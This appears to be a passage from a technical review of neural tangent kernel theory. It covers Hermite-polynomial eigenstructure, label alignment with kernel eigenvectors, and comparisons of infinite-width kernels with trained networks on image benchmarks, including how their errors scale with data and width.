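We can expect these properties in image tasks regardless of the kernel, because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object and a cat is still a cat when it moves across the picture. Locality helps most with high-dimensional inputs, because it replaces d in the exponent of the learning curve with the much smaller q. Favero (2025) similarly finds in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* that infinitely wide convolutional networks overcome the curse of dimensionality if the target is local, because they adapt to the target's spatial scale.

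The advantage carries over to real images. Misiakiewicz and Mei cite CIFAR-10 accuracies of 80.9% for a one-layer convolutional kernel and 88.2% for a three-layer one, whereas Zhang and colleagues' Gaussian kernel on raw pixels reached 54%. Depth therefore helps convolutional kernels, but the exact theory covers only one layer. It also assumes that pixels are independent of each other, which is not true of photographs.

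### The modes of real images

Correlations between pixels concentrate the variance of images in relatively few directions, which also changes the modes of fully connected kernels. In *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) proposed a formula for the resulting modes, called the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz (an ansatz is an assumed form that one then checks). It applies to rotation-invariant kernels, including the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels and the NTKs of fully connected networks.

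The formula needs only the covariance matrix of the inputs and the kernel itself. Let γᵢ be the variance of the inputs along their i-th principal direction, and let zᵢ be an input's coordinate in that direction divided by √γᵢ. For inputs whose length is typical of the data, one can write the kernel as a power series,

K(x, x′) = Σ c_k(x·x′)^k/k!

Each mode corresponds to a list α = (α₁, α₂, …) of whole numbers, one for each direction. The ansatz is

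φ_α = h_α₁(z₁)·h_α₂(z₂)·…

λ_α = c_|α| × γ₁^α₁ × γ₂^α₂ × …

where |α| is the sum of the list, which is the degree of the polynomial. The functions h are the Hermite polynomials: h₀ = 1, h₁ = z, h₂ = (z² − 1)/√2 and so on. They are independent, in the sense used for modes, if z follows a normal distribution.

A single direction shows where these polynomials come from. The features of a wide kernel are then close to multiples of 1, x, x² and so on, each much smaller on average than the one before. The largest feature, the constant, gives the first mode, and x gives the second. The feature x² overlaps with the constant, so only x² minus its average is new, and this is a multiple of h₂. Higher powers give the other Hermite polynomials in the same way, with eigenvalues c_kγ^k. For normally distributed inputs in any number of directions, Karkada and colleagues prove that the ansatz becomes exact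 for the Gaussian kernel as its length scale grows, and for power-series kernels as their coefficients c_k fall faster and faster.

Suppose two directions have variances γ = (1, 0.1), with c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.5. The table gives each mode's learnability for an effective ridge of κ = 0.2, leaving out the constant mode.

| Mode | Eigenvalue | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong direction, z₁ | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.83 |
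| Square of the strong direction | 0.5 × 1² = 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Weak direction, z₂ | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Product z₁z₂ | 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Square of the weak direction | 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005 | 0.02 |

Kernel regression learns the square of the strong direction before it learns a linear function of the weak direction. But when inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, it learns linear functions before quadratic ones.

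The ansatz requires c_k to be much larger than γ₁c_(k+1), a condition this example meets only loosely. With c₀ = 1 and no terms above the square, the kernel is 1 + x·x′ + (x·x′)²/4, and one can calculate its modes exactly for normal inputs. The mode made up mainly of the strong direction's square then has an eigenvalue of 0.36, instead of the 0.5 in the table. The other four eigenvalues change little or not at all, so the order stays the same.

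Karkada and colleagues checked the ansatz against the eigenvalues and modes of measured kernel matrices. They used a Gaussian kernel on CIFAR-5m (more than five million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10), a Laplacian kernel on SVHN, and a ReLU NTK on ImageNet images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. Modes with nearly equal eigenvalues can mix, so they compared groups of modes with similar eigenvalues instead of single modes. The predictions were close to the measurements in all three cases.

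Next they put the predicted eigenvalues into the formula for test error. For targets made of a single Hermite polynomial, this gave accurate learning curves without computing a kernel matrix. They also used real labels, in tasks such as telling vehicles from animals or odd house numbers from even ones. For these they had to estimate the target's coefficients from 80,000 labelled images. Hermite polynomials overlap on real images, which are not exactly normally distributed, so the researchers first removed from each polynomial its overlap with the earlier ones. The predicted curves matched the measured ones well. A model with equal variance in every direction gave poor predictions.

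Some of this success depended on preparing the data. For the Laplacian and ReLU kernels, Karkada and colleagues partly evened out the variances and scaled every image to the same length. Without the scaling, the predictions for the Laplacian kernel on real labels no longer matched experiment.

The ansatz breaks down when the kernel is too narrow, because c_k then falls too slowly. The Laplacian and ReLU kernels also need inputs of nearly equal length, which requires the variance to be spread over many directions. The effective dimension, (Σγᵢ)²/Σγᵢ², measures this spread, and a value of about 20 is usually enough for the Laplacian kernel. In the example with two directions it is only 1.2. The smooth Gaussian kernel does not have this requirement, and the ansatz held for it on CIFAR-5m at an effective dimension of about 9. Finally, the inputs must be close enough to normally distributed. Agreement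 was better on the more complicated datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, than on MNIST, and it was worst on a table of mushroom characteristics.

The ansatz also helps predict training times outside the lazy regime. Karkada and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 8,192 units, scaled so that their features changed substantially, on one Hermite polynomial at a time. On both normal inputs and CIFAR-5m, the time needed to reach an error of 0.1 was proportional to λ^(−1/2), compared with λ^(−1) for lazy networks. In the example above, a lazy network would take 5 times as long to learn the weak direction as the square of the strong direction, and a feature-learning network would take about 2.2 times as long. Both would learn the two functions in the same order, so the initial kernel helps predict learning order even in networks whose kernel changes during training. But the experiment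 does not show whether learning one part of a target makes another part easier to learn, which matters for parities and compositional targets.

### Where real labels lie

Arora and colleagues found in 2019 that the true labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10 lie mostly along the top eigenvectors of the kernel matrix. Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, measured the alignment further down the spectrum. They trained five-layer convolutional and fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and computed the empirical NTK on batches of 100 images. Apart from the top few eigenvectors, the labels' power along an eigenvector was roughly proportional to the square of its eigenvalue. This relation held at initialisation and throughout training.

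Marreddy and Liu trace this alignment to the principle that similar inputs have similar labels. For two inputs separated by a small angle θ, the kernel matrix has one eigenvector for what their labels share and another for how they differ. The second eigenvector's eigenvalue is 1 − K(x, x′), which is proportional to θ because of the square-root term. If labels change at most in proportion to distance, their power along the second eigenvector, (y₁ − y₂)²/2, is at most proportional to θ², and so to the square of the eigenvalue.

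The argument shows why the power should be small, but it does not establish the exponent of 2. It gives only an upper limit, and the power can be zero, as it is along the second eigenvector when two nearby images belong to the same class and so have identical labels. For larger datasets, the theorem guarantees only one such eigenvector for a close pair of inputs, whereas the measured relation covers most of the spectrum and still lacks a full explanation.

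Alignment does explain the speed of training well. The initial error, f₀ − y, includes the network's random output. Marreddy and Liu found that the squared component of this error along each kernel eigenvector was roughly proportional to its eigenvalue λᵢ. The training loss after t steps with learning rate η should then be proportional to Σλᵢ(1 − ηλᵢ)^(2t). This prediction closely matched the training curve of a convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while the standard upper bound on the loss, which uses only the smallest eigenvalue, hardly fell.

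The implication for test error is less certain. Marreddy and Liu substitute the relation into Arora and colleagues' bound, where yᵀK⁻¹y becomes a constant times the sum of the eigenvalues. This sum grows in proportion to n, so the bound improves with more data only if the "constant" shrinks, and their proof does not show that it does.

When the kernel is measured also matters. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel at the Edge of Stability*, found that larger learning rates shift the labels' power towards the leading eigenvectors of the final NTK. Alignment with the kernel after training is therefore partly a result of training on those labels, so citing it to explain why the network could learn them would be circular. Only alignment with the initial kernel can serve as that explanation.

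### How much of the objection survives

The strict form of the objection fails. Karkada and colleagues get the modes and eigenvalues from the inputs alone, and they measure a target's coefficients without choosing a kernel. They then use the same coefficients to predict learning curves for different kernels. One can therefore find out whether a task suits a kernel without first training that kernel on the task.

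A weaker form of the problem remains, because the coefficients still come from labels. None of this work derives them from an account of how images get their labels. The best available explanations for the alignment are locality and insensitivity to shifts, which are plausible on independent grounds and greatly reduce the data needed. But Karkada and colleagues' formula does not cover convolutional kernels, which exploit these properties, or explain why labels should depend mainly on low-degree polynomials of the directions in which images vary most. Selection may be part of the answer, since researchers kept the architectures that worked on images and built benchmarks from categories that people find easy to see.

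Good alignment also does not guarantee that a network learns what people intended. It may learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the labels for an incidental reason, such as the grass in most pictures of cows. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) analyses shortcuts in linear networks, whose infinite-width NTK is proportional to x·x′. Its modes are the principal directions of the inputs, with eigenvalues proportional to their variances. If the background and the animal's shape are two such directions, and the background has ten times the variance, gradient flow fits the background's contribution to the labels ten times as fast. Test images from the same source have the same backgrounds, so a network can rely on the background and still have a low test error.

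## Infinite-width kernels compared with trained networks, 2019–2021

Alignment with the initial NTK explains a network's success only if the network performs about as well as its kernel. From 2019, better algorithms for infinite-width kernels let researchers compare a kernel with a trained network of the same architecture on the same images. The results depended on the architecture, the training method and the amount of data.

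### An exact kernel for convolutional networks

*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) gave the first efficient algorithm for the exact NTK of a convolutional network with pooling. In a fully connected network, the similarity of two images at each layer is a single number. A convolutional network has a signal at every position in the image, and global pooling averages these signals, so the kernel has to compare every position in one image with every position in the other. For CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 images, that makes about a million comparisons per layer for each pair of images. The algorithm updates these similarities much as in the fully connected case, then combines them over the 3 × 3 patches that the filters cover.

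The comparison networks had 1,024 channels per layer. Arora and colleagues trained them on squared error without weight decay, batch normalisation (which rescales the signals between layers) or data augmentation (which adds altered copies of the training images). The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
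| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

The best kernel reached 77.43%, about ten points above the previous record for a fixed kernel and about six points below the best network. Some shallow kernels were more accurate than their networks, although the three-layer network without pooling never fully fitted its training data. Pooling helped both methods. Without pooling, extra depth raised the network's accuracy by more than 15 points but did not improve the kernel's.

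Arora and colleagues conclude that finite width has benefits and that theories of the NTK regime cannot fully explain the success of neural networks. The second conclusion follows from the table, but the first is less certain because the networks differed from the kernel in more than width. They chose the best of three learning rates without requiring training to stay lazy. They also multiplied the network's output by 0.05 to keep its initial value small, and by Chizat and colleagues' criterion, a small multiplier makes training less lazy at any given width. The six-point gap therefore measures the combined effect of finite width and the other departures from the lazy regime.

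### Changing the training method

To separate these effects, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, varied one part of the training method at a time. They used a fully connected network with three layers of 2,048 units, a convolutional network with eight layers of 512 channels, and the same convolutional network with global pooling. Basic training meant gradient descent on squared error with a small learning rate and no regularisation, which is as close as a finite network gets to the theory's assumptions. Tuned training allowed weight decay, a large learning rate and early stopping. Lee and colleagues tuned the ridge parameter for the kernels.

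| Architecture | Network, basic training | Network, tuned training | NTK | NTK, whitened images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2% | 55.4% | 58.3% | 59.7% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 60.7% | 77.5% | 66.8% | 69.8% |
| Convolutional, pooling | 80.6% | 82.4% | 77.0% | 83.2% |

After basic training, two of the three networks were less accurate than their kernels. Much of the fully connected network's deficit came from the part of its random initial function that remained after training. Subtracting the initial output raised its accuracy from 46.2% to 51.7%, and averaging the outputs of 64 networks with different initial weights raised it to about 58%, matching the kernel. Averaging brought the pooled network to about 85%, above the best kernel without augmentation, so randomness does not explain the difference between that network and the kernels.

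Tuned training helped the convolutional network without pooling most, by 17 points. Weight decay and large learning rates both make a network behave differently from its kernel, even at large widths. Weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero, whereas a kernel's ridge in effect pulls them towards their initial values. A large learning rate moves training to a region where the loss is less sharply curved. Alone, each change usually added only one or two points. For the network without pooling, most of the gain came from combining weight decay with early stopping.

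Whitening, shown in the last column, changes the data by making the variances of the images' principal directions more equal. Complete whitening harmed both networks and kernels, but partial whitening raised the pooled kernel's accuracy from 77.0% to 83.2%. With the same preprocessing and basic training, the pooled network reached 83.8%, or 84.9% with a different scaling of its weights. Partial whitening can therefore close most of the gap that Arora and colleagues found, without any change to the kernel's formula.

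Lee and colleagues conclude that kernels outperform fully connected networks but underperform convolutional ones. The advantage over fully connected networks depends on leaving out data augmentation. With augmentation and tuned training, the fully connected network reached 69.4%, while the best corresponding kernel reached 62.4%. Augmentation is harder to use with kernels because the kernel matrix grows with the square of the number of images. They worked around this by fitting separate kernel predictors to differently augmented copies of the training set and averaging their predictions.

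They also compared the NTK with the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel, which corresponds to a network in which only the last layer learns. The NNGP kernel was usually slightly better. For the pooled architecture with augmentation, it reached 84.8%, compared with 83.7% for the NTK. In the infinite-width limit, training the hidden layers therefore brought no consistent advantage over leaving them random.

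Lee and colleagues also found that slow optimisation can hide what a lazy network's kernel could achieve, as in Chizat and colleagues' image experiments. After more than ten million training steps, their linearised version of the pooled network still fitted less than 90% of its training data. Its test accuracy was about 70%, compared with 77.0% for the exact solution with the infinite-width kernel. Pooling widens the spread between the kernel's largest and smallest eigenvalues by a factor of about 1,024, the number of pixel positions.

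### What disappears at infinite width

A convolutional layer uses the same filters at every position, so shifting an image shifts the layer's signals in the same way, a property called equivariance. The infinite-width kernel of a convolutional network without pooling does not capture this property, because a network with separate random filters at each position has the same kernel. Sharing filters between positions therefore has no effect on the predictions in that limit.

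Lee and colleagues tested whether finite networks benefit from equivariance by shifting the test images. A wide convolutional network without pooling lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one. A narrower version with 128 channels and weight decay lost accuracy much more slowly. This architecture was also most accurate at an intermediate width, even though every width tested was overparameterised. A benefit from equivariance that fades as the network approaches its kernel would explain this, whereas double descent does not.

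Attention layers, which weight each part of an input by its relevance to the others, can lose their function in a similar way. In *Infinite attention*, Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) examined a scaling that earlier work had used to obtain a tractable limit. If the parameters that determine relevance are initialised independently, every part of the input receives the same weight in this limit, so the layer just averages the parts. Hron and colleagues avoided this by letting the number of parallel attention units grow too, and the resulting kernels improved moderately on earlier Gaussian-process results for CIFAR-10.

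### Small datasets

Kernels did well when data were scarce. In *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks*, Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2019) tested the fully connected NTK on 90 UCI classification datasets, none with more than 5,000 examples. They used it in a support vector machine, which replaces squared error with a loss based on the margin between classes. Its average accuracy was 81.95%, compared with 81.56% for random forests, the previous best method on these datasets, and about 81.0% for neural networks with 512 units per layer.

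These averages are close, and the network and the NTK were also within five percentage points of each other on every dataset, while random forests sometimes differed from both by as much as 20. The NTK therefore describes fairly ordinary networks well on small tabular datasets, even at widths far below those the proofs require.

In a second experiment, the researchers compared a 14-layer convolutional NTK with ResNet-34, a standard deep network, on small random subsets of CIFAR-10.

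| Training images | ResNet-34 | Convolutional NTK |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.59% | 15.33% |
| 40 | 19.52% | 21.34% |
| 160 | 28.30% | 30.48% |
| 320 | 33.15% | 36.57% |
| 640 | 41.66% | 42.63% |
| 1,280 | 49.14% | 48.86% |

The kernel's lead peaked at 320 images and was gone by 1,280. The comparison favoured the network in one respect, because its figures are the best test accuracies over the whole of training. ResNet-34 is not the finite-width version of this kernel, so the difference in accuracy can't be attributed to infinite width alone. Arora and colleagues suggest that the kernel did better because it has no random initial weights and therefore has lower variance. This is consistent with the effect of averaging on fully connected networks in Lee and colleagues' study.

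A third experiment applied the kernel to features from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. With one to eight positive examples per class, replacing the usual linear classifier with a convolutional NTK raised precision by about one point on features from the last layers and by two or three on features from the middle layers. The kernel was only combining features that the network had already learned.

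### Kernels with more data

Later work made kernels considerably more accurate on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. *Neural Kernels Without Tangents* (2020) built kernels from the operations of the "Myrtle" networks, which use only 3 × 3 convolutions, 2 × 2 pooling and ReLU. The best kernel reached 89.8% accuracy. However, Lee and colleagues point out that it does not correspond to any finite network and that its designers tuned it on the test set.

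Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, spread the computation over many machines, which let them use up to five million training examples. At that size, the kernel matrix alone took up about 100 terabytes. A Myrtle kernel reached 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when augmentation expanded the dataset twentyfold.

| Method | Kernel | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
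|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues, 2019 | fixed | 77.4% |
| Lee and colleagues, 2020, with augmentation | fixed | 84.8% |
| *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*, 2020 | fixed | 89.8% |
| Adlam and colleagues, 2023 | fixed | 91.2% |
| Deep kernel machine, 2024 | learned | 94.5% |
| Ten-layer Myrtle network with augmentation, 2020 | none | 96.0% |

The Myrtle network made fewer than half as many errors as the best fixed kernel. Networks pretrained on much larger image collections now exceed 99% accuracy, but part of that advantage comes from the additional data. The deep kernel machine in the table comes from *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines* (2024). It adapts its representation to the data, so its higher accuracy does not support the fixed-kernel account.

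The size of the gap also depends on the task, and fixed kernels can be competitive on fairly large datasets as well as small ones. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Adlam and colleagues' kernel reached 44.7% accuracy without data augmentation, between published figures of 43.1% for a ResNet-18 and 45.4% for a newer architecture. It also exceeded the best reported results on three of six tests that involved predicting how mutations affect a viral protein. On a benchmark of about 400,000 molecules, a graph kernel had an average precision of 0.265, compared with 0.227 for a similar finite network and 0.301 for the best method.

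### Tasks made from the kernel's own modes

All these comparisons used labels that people had chosen. In 2021, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard constructed labels whose alignment with the kernel they could control (*What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*). They replaced each CIFAR-10 image's class with +1 or −1, according to the sign at that image of an eigenfunction φᵢ of a network's NTK at initialisation. Labels from the first eigenfunctions were well aligned with the kernel, and labels from the thousandth were poorly aligned.

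They trained a fully connected network, the small convolutional network LeNet and ResNet-18 on these tasks, along with a linearised version of each, whose kernel is fixed. Accuracy tended to fall as i increased, for both the networks and their linearised versions. Tasks less aligned with the initial kernel therefore tended to be harder, even for networks whose kernels changed during training.

The linearised models were nevertheless more accurate on these tasks, sometimes by a wide margin. The table shows one case. Random guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

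| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linearised at initialisation | 92.8% |
| Network | 64.7% |
| Linearised after training | 57.8% |

The last row uses the network's after-kernel. All three models had the same architecture, images and labels, so the comparison isolates the change in the kernel, which made the predictions much worse.

To explain this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured how the alignment of each φᵢ with the kernel changed during training. They trained networks on labels from the 20th, 100th or 800th eigenfunction. At initialisation, alignment fell steadily as i increased. After 100 epochs, alignment had risen by orders of magnitude and peaked at the eigenfunction used for the labels. They describe the change as a rotation of the kernel along a single axis, towards the labels.

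Higher alignment normally predicts lower error, but this assumes that the kernel was chosen without using the training labels. Suppose, as a simplified case, that training adds 100·g(x)g(x′) to the kernel, where g is a function that matches the training labels. The squared norm of g under the new kernel is then at most 1/100. Kernel regression favours functions with small norm, so it returns something close to g, and its predictions on new images are only as good as g's. If the network has found a g that matches the labels partly by chance, the new kernel reinforces that error.

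The design favours the linearised models because the labels come from the modes of their own kernel, so the experiment is not evidence that fixed kernels are better on natural tasks. On tasks with linear targets, the networks were more accurate than their linearisations, and the gap also varied with the architecture and the size of the training set. The experiment does refute the assumption that a network always gains by changing its kernel.

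### The order of difficulty and the level of error

Alignment with the initial kernel can predict which of two tasks will be easier for the network, even when the kernel's error differs from the network's. If the network's error is an increasing function of the kernel's error, the two methods rank all tasks in the same order, however much their errors differ. In the eigenfunction experiments, the initial kernel predicted this order well but predicted the network's error badly, with a difference of 28 percentage points in the case above.

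A ranking is enough for some purposes. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* uses a feature's alignment with the empirical NTK to measure its "availability", or how easily a network learns it, and separately measures how well the feature agrees with the true labels. But a ranking can't be used to predict how many examples a network needs to reach a given accuracy, as the test error formula can for kernels.

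A kernel may also fail to rank architectures correctly on a single task, even if it ranks tasks correctly for a single architecture. In their study of exact kernels, Arora and colleagues suggested choosing architectures by computing their kernels on a small sample. With 2,000 training images, kernels with pooling scored 50–52% and those without it 41–43%, matching the benefit of pooling in trained networks. But without pooling, the small-sample kernel scored slightly lower with 21 layers than with six, while the trained network scored more than 11 points higher.

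## How error falls with data and width, 2020–2026

The ranking of two methods can change with the amount of training data, as Arora and colleagues found with small subsets of CIFAR-10. How fast error falls as data increase is therefore a stricter test of the kernel account than accuracy at one dataset size. Test error often follows an approximate power law, falling as n^−β, where n is the number of training examples. Kernel theory predicts the exponent β, and since 2020 researchers have compared its predictions with the exponents of trained networks.

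### Power laws from eigenvalues

Suppose, as in the earlier discussion of noisy labels, that the eigenvalues are λᵢ = i^(−a) and the target's power in mode i is vᵢ² = i^(−b), with a and b both above 1. With no noise and no ridge, the learnabilities λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) sum to n, so κ is comparable to the n-th eigenvalue, n^(−a), and kernel regression learns roughly the first n modes.

The modes beyond the n-th hold a total power of about n^(−(b − 1))/(b − 1), nearly all of which the prediction misses. It also misses a share of about κ/λᵢ of each stronger mode, which adds κ²Σi^(2a − b), summed over the first n modes. If b is below 2a + 1, this sum grows as n^(2a − b + 1), and the added error is again proportional to n^(−(b − 1)). If b is above 2a + 1, the sum stays finite and the added error is proportional to κ², or n^(−2a). The factor E₀ tends to a constant, so

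test error ∝ n^(−β), where β = min(b − 1, 2a).

With a = 1.2 and b = 1.5, β is 0.5, so quadrupling the data halves the error. With b = 5, β is 2.4 instead of 4, because the error on even the strongest mode falls no faster than n^(−2a).

Label noise lowers the exponent. If a tuned ridge lets the kernel learn k modes, the power in the unlearned modes is about k^(−(b − 1)) and the noise adds about σ²k/n. The two balance when k is proportional to n^(1/b), which gives β = (b − 1)/b if b is below 2a + 1. For b = 1.5, noise lowers β from 0.5 to 0.33. Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws*, derive a formula of this type and interpret the exponent as measuring redundancy in the data. They state that the law also covers transformers that learn features. If the formula uses the spectrum of the initial kernel, the experiments described below are evidence against that claim.

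### Four kinds of scaling

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, used the spectral argument to explain why power laws are so common. They considered random targets whose power along each mode is proportional to that mode's eigenvalue, for which b = a and the error falls as n^(−(a − 1)). If data are unlimited and the model has only m random features, the error falls as m^(−(a − 1)), because examples and features are interchangeable in the formula.

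The exponent also depends on the geometry of the data. Images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and Bahri and colleagues model that part as a smooth surface of dimension D. A kernel with t derivatives on such a surface has eigenvalues that fall at least as fast as i^(−(1 + t/D)). The eigenvalues of typical kernels fall no faster, so β = t/D. A simpler argument gives the same dependence on D. The distance from a new input to the nearest training example shrinks as n^(−1/D), and the error of a smooth prediction is proportional to some power of that distance. Since D can be much smaller than the number of pixels, the exponent can be much larger than the 0.0025 that smoothness alone guarantees for 784-pixel images.

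To test this, Bahri and colleagues trained networks to imitate other, randomly initialised networks with two to nine inputs. The measured exponents were close to 4/D. On standard image datasets, the relation between the exponent and the estimated dimension was much less clear.

They call this behaviour resolution-limited, and it applies to whichever resource is scarcer, data or model size. When the more plentiful resource grows instead, the error approaches a limit, and the remaining gap shrinks as 1/n or 1/width whatever the dataset. They call this variance-limited scaling, and they measured exponents close to 1 for many networks and datasets. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) traces the 1/width gap in overparameterised models to random variation in the finite-width NTK.

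The theory explains the form of the curves better than the exponents of trained networks. On CIFAR-10 with its real labels, Bahri and colleagues found that fixed infinite-width kernels had markedly smaller exponents than fully trained networks. The comparison mixed architectures and training methods, so it could not show what caused the difference.

### One network and its own kernels

*Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) compared a Myrtle convolutional network, with 64 channels in its first layer, with its empirical NTK at initialisation and the corresponding infinite-width NTK. The comparison used matched conditions, and the task was to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large set of synthetic images.

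Vyas and colleagues used the NTK parameterisation, whose 1/√m factors make the network and both kernels equivalent as width grows. They trained all three on squared error by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. They used the same momentum, batch size and learning rate for all three, choosing a learning rate low enough for kernel training to converge, and stopped each run at its lowest test error.

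The table gives the fitted exponents and works out what they imply for larger datasets.

| Model | β | Error left after 10 times more data | Error left after 100 times more data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical NTK at initialisation | 0.185 | 65% | 43% | 42 times |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 61% | 37% | 26 times |
| Network | 0.307 | 49% | 24% | 10 times |

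If the network and the infinite-width kernel both start with an error of 10%, using a hundred times as much data reduces the network's error to 2.4% and the kernel's to 3.7%. The kernel would need about 760 times the starting amount of data to reach 2.4%. A modest gap in error at one dataset size can therefore mean a large difference in how much data each method needs to reach the same error.

These figures assume a pure power law. Vyas and colleagues fitted the form A(1/n + c)^β, where the constant c allows for a floor on a given model's error. The network's measured error fell from 15.0% with 500 images to 4.1% with 64,000, an average exponent of 0.27. The fitted exponent is higher because c accounts for part of the slowdown.

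They then varied the network's training. For comparison, the infinite-width kernel's exponent was 0.213, or 0.219 without early stopping.

| Change to the network | β |
|---|---|
| None | 0.307 |
| 16 channels | 0.276 |
| 1,024 channels | 0.279 |
| Learning rate 3 times higher | 0.333 |
| Learning rate 10 times lower | 0.262 |
| Learning rate 1,000 times lower | 0.204 |
| All examples in every step | 0.294 |
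| No momentum | 0.310 |
| No early stopping, 512 channels | 0.292 |

The network kept its advantage under every change except the very low learning rate, which brought its exponent slightly below that of the infinite-width kernel. Much of the advantage therefore depends on taking large steps. It is unclear whether any of it would remain with infinitely small steps. On an artificial task, where the label was the product of two of 30 noisy inputs, the network still beat both kernels at the lowest learning rates. Vyas and colleagues lacked the resources to run the corresponding test on images at several widths.

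The second image task was to tell odd from even house numbers in SVHN with a five-layer convolutional network. The exponents were 0.28 for the network, 0.22 for the infinite-width NTK and 0.19 for the empirical NTK. The network outperformed both kernels even on small datasets, which it had not done on the dogs-and-horses task.

The evidence is narrow. Both image tasks use convolutional networks to sort small images into two classes, and the images in one task are synthetic. Vyas and colleagues do not claim that the result holds for every dataset or architecture. They cite two earlier studies, by Paccolat and colleagues and by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, that also found better exponents for networks than for empirical NTKs, but neither included the infinite-width kernel.

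### Networks that are too wide

Vyas and colleagues also varied the width while keeping the number of dog and horse images at 4,000, because the network and its kernels must agree at infinite width. The empirical NTK's error fell steadily towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The network's error fell at first, then rose towards the same value. The rise was clearer on the house numbers, where using only 1,000 training images made it feasible to test up to 4,096 channels. The artificial task showed the same pattern.

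Here, bringing the network closer to its kernel removes part of its advantage, which conflicts with using the infinite-width limit to explain why networks of ordinary width succeed. If a network predicted well because it was close to its kernel, bringing it closer should do no harm. Random variation around the limit does not explain the result either, because it would make the finite network worse than its kernel.

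The theorems behind the limit apply when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, but in practice the width is usually far smaller, even in networks wide enough to fit every label. Vyas and colleagues still measured an exponent of 0.279 with 1,024 channels, so a network would have to be wider than any they could test to reach the kernel's exponent.

The eventual rise in error is specific to the lazy limit, so it is no reason to expect extra width to harm networks with the 1/m factor, which keep learning features.

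### The kernel after training

If a network outperforms its initial kernel, its final kernel may explain the difference. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tested this by training a network normally up to some point and then switching to linearised training, which fixes the NTK at its value at that point. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where a full training run was 200 epochs (passes through the data).

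The kernel changed fastest in the first two or three epochs, then more slowly at a constant rate. Switching from ordinary to linearised training after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error of linearised training from the start, and switching after 30 to 90 epochs gave about the same error as ordinary training throughout. In the first few epochs, ordinary training did better than linearised training even at a very low learning rate, so large steps were not the only reason for the difference.

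However, the linearised model starts from the predictions the network has already learned, so its accuracy depends on both the quality of the kernel and the progress made before the switch.

Long (2021), in *Properties of the After Kernel*, avoided this problem by discarding the trained network's predictions and fitting a support vector machine to its gradient features alone. He named the kernel of these features the after-kernel. He tested the method on two pairs of MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10's cats and dogs, using a convolutional network and a fully connected network with about 100,000 parameters each.

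The after-kernel was much more accurate than the initial kernel for the fully connected network on digits and for the convolutional network on cats and dogs. For the convolutional network on digits, the initial kernel was already good, so there was little to gain. Most of the improvement came within a few epochs. For much of training, the classifier built on the current kernel had a lower test error than the network, but the network caught up later.

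Long also trained networks at different learning rates until they reached the same training loss. Higher rates produced better after-kernels. This is consistent with Vyas and colleagues' experiment, in which the network lost its advantage at a very low learning rate. But Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues showed, using constructed labels, that training does not always improve the kernel.

### No frozen kernel is enough

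The early improvement suggested that the kernel account might still hold if a network quickly finds a good kernel and then behaves like kernel regression with that kernel. To test this, Vyas and colleagues separated the number of images used to train the network, m, from the number used to fit its after-kernel, n.

When m and n were equal, the after-kernel's learning curve nearly coincided with the network's, even when the kernel was fitted to fresh images. The change in the kernel is therefore enough to explain the network's accuracy at each dataset size.

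But with n fixed at 500, the after-kernel's error kept falling as m rose from 500 to 1,024,000. Kernels frozen after training on 16,000 and 64,000 images had exponents of 0.103 and 0.097, below the initial kernel's 0.185. These frozen kernels already predicted well from a few hundred examples, so they had less left to gain, and the kernel from 64,000 images was the better of the two despite its lower exponent. A network's kernel, unlike a frozen one, also improves with more data, and this improvement accounts for a large part of the network's exponent.

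Vyas and colleagues found a similar pattern over training time, using 64,000 images. For about the first 140 steps, less than half an epoch, the kernel hardly changed and the network performed like its initial NTK. The error obtained with the current kernel then fell roughly as a power of training time until the network had nearly fitted its data. Kernels frozen after 10 and 32 epochs also had worse exponents than the network.

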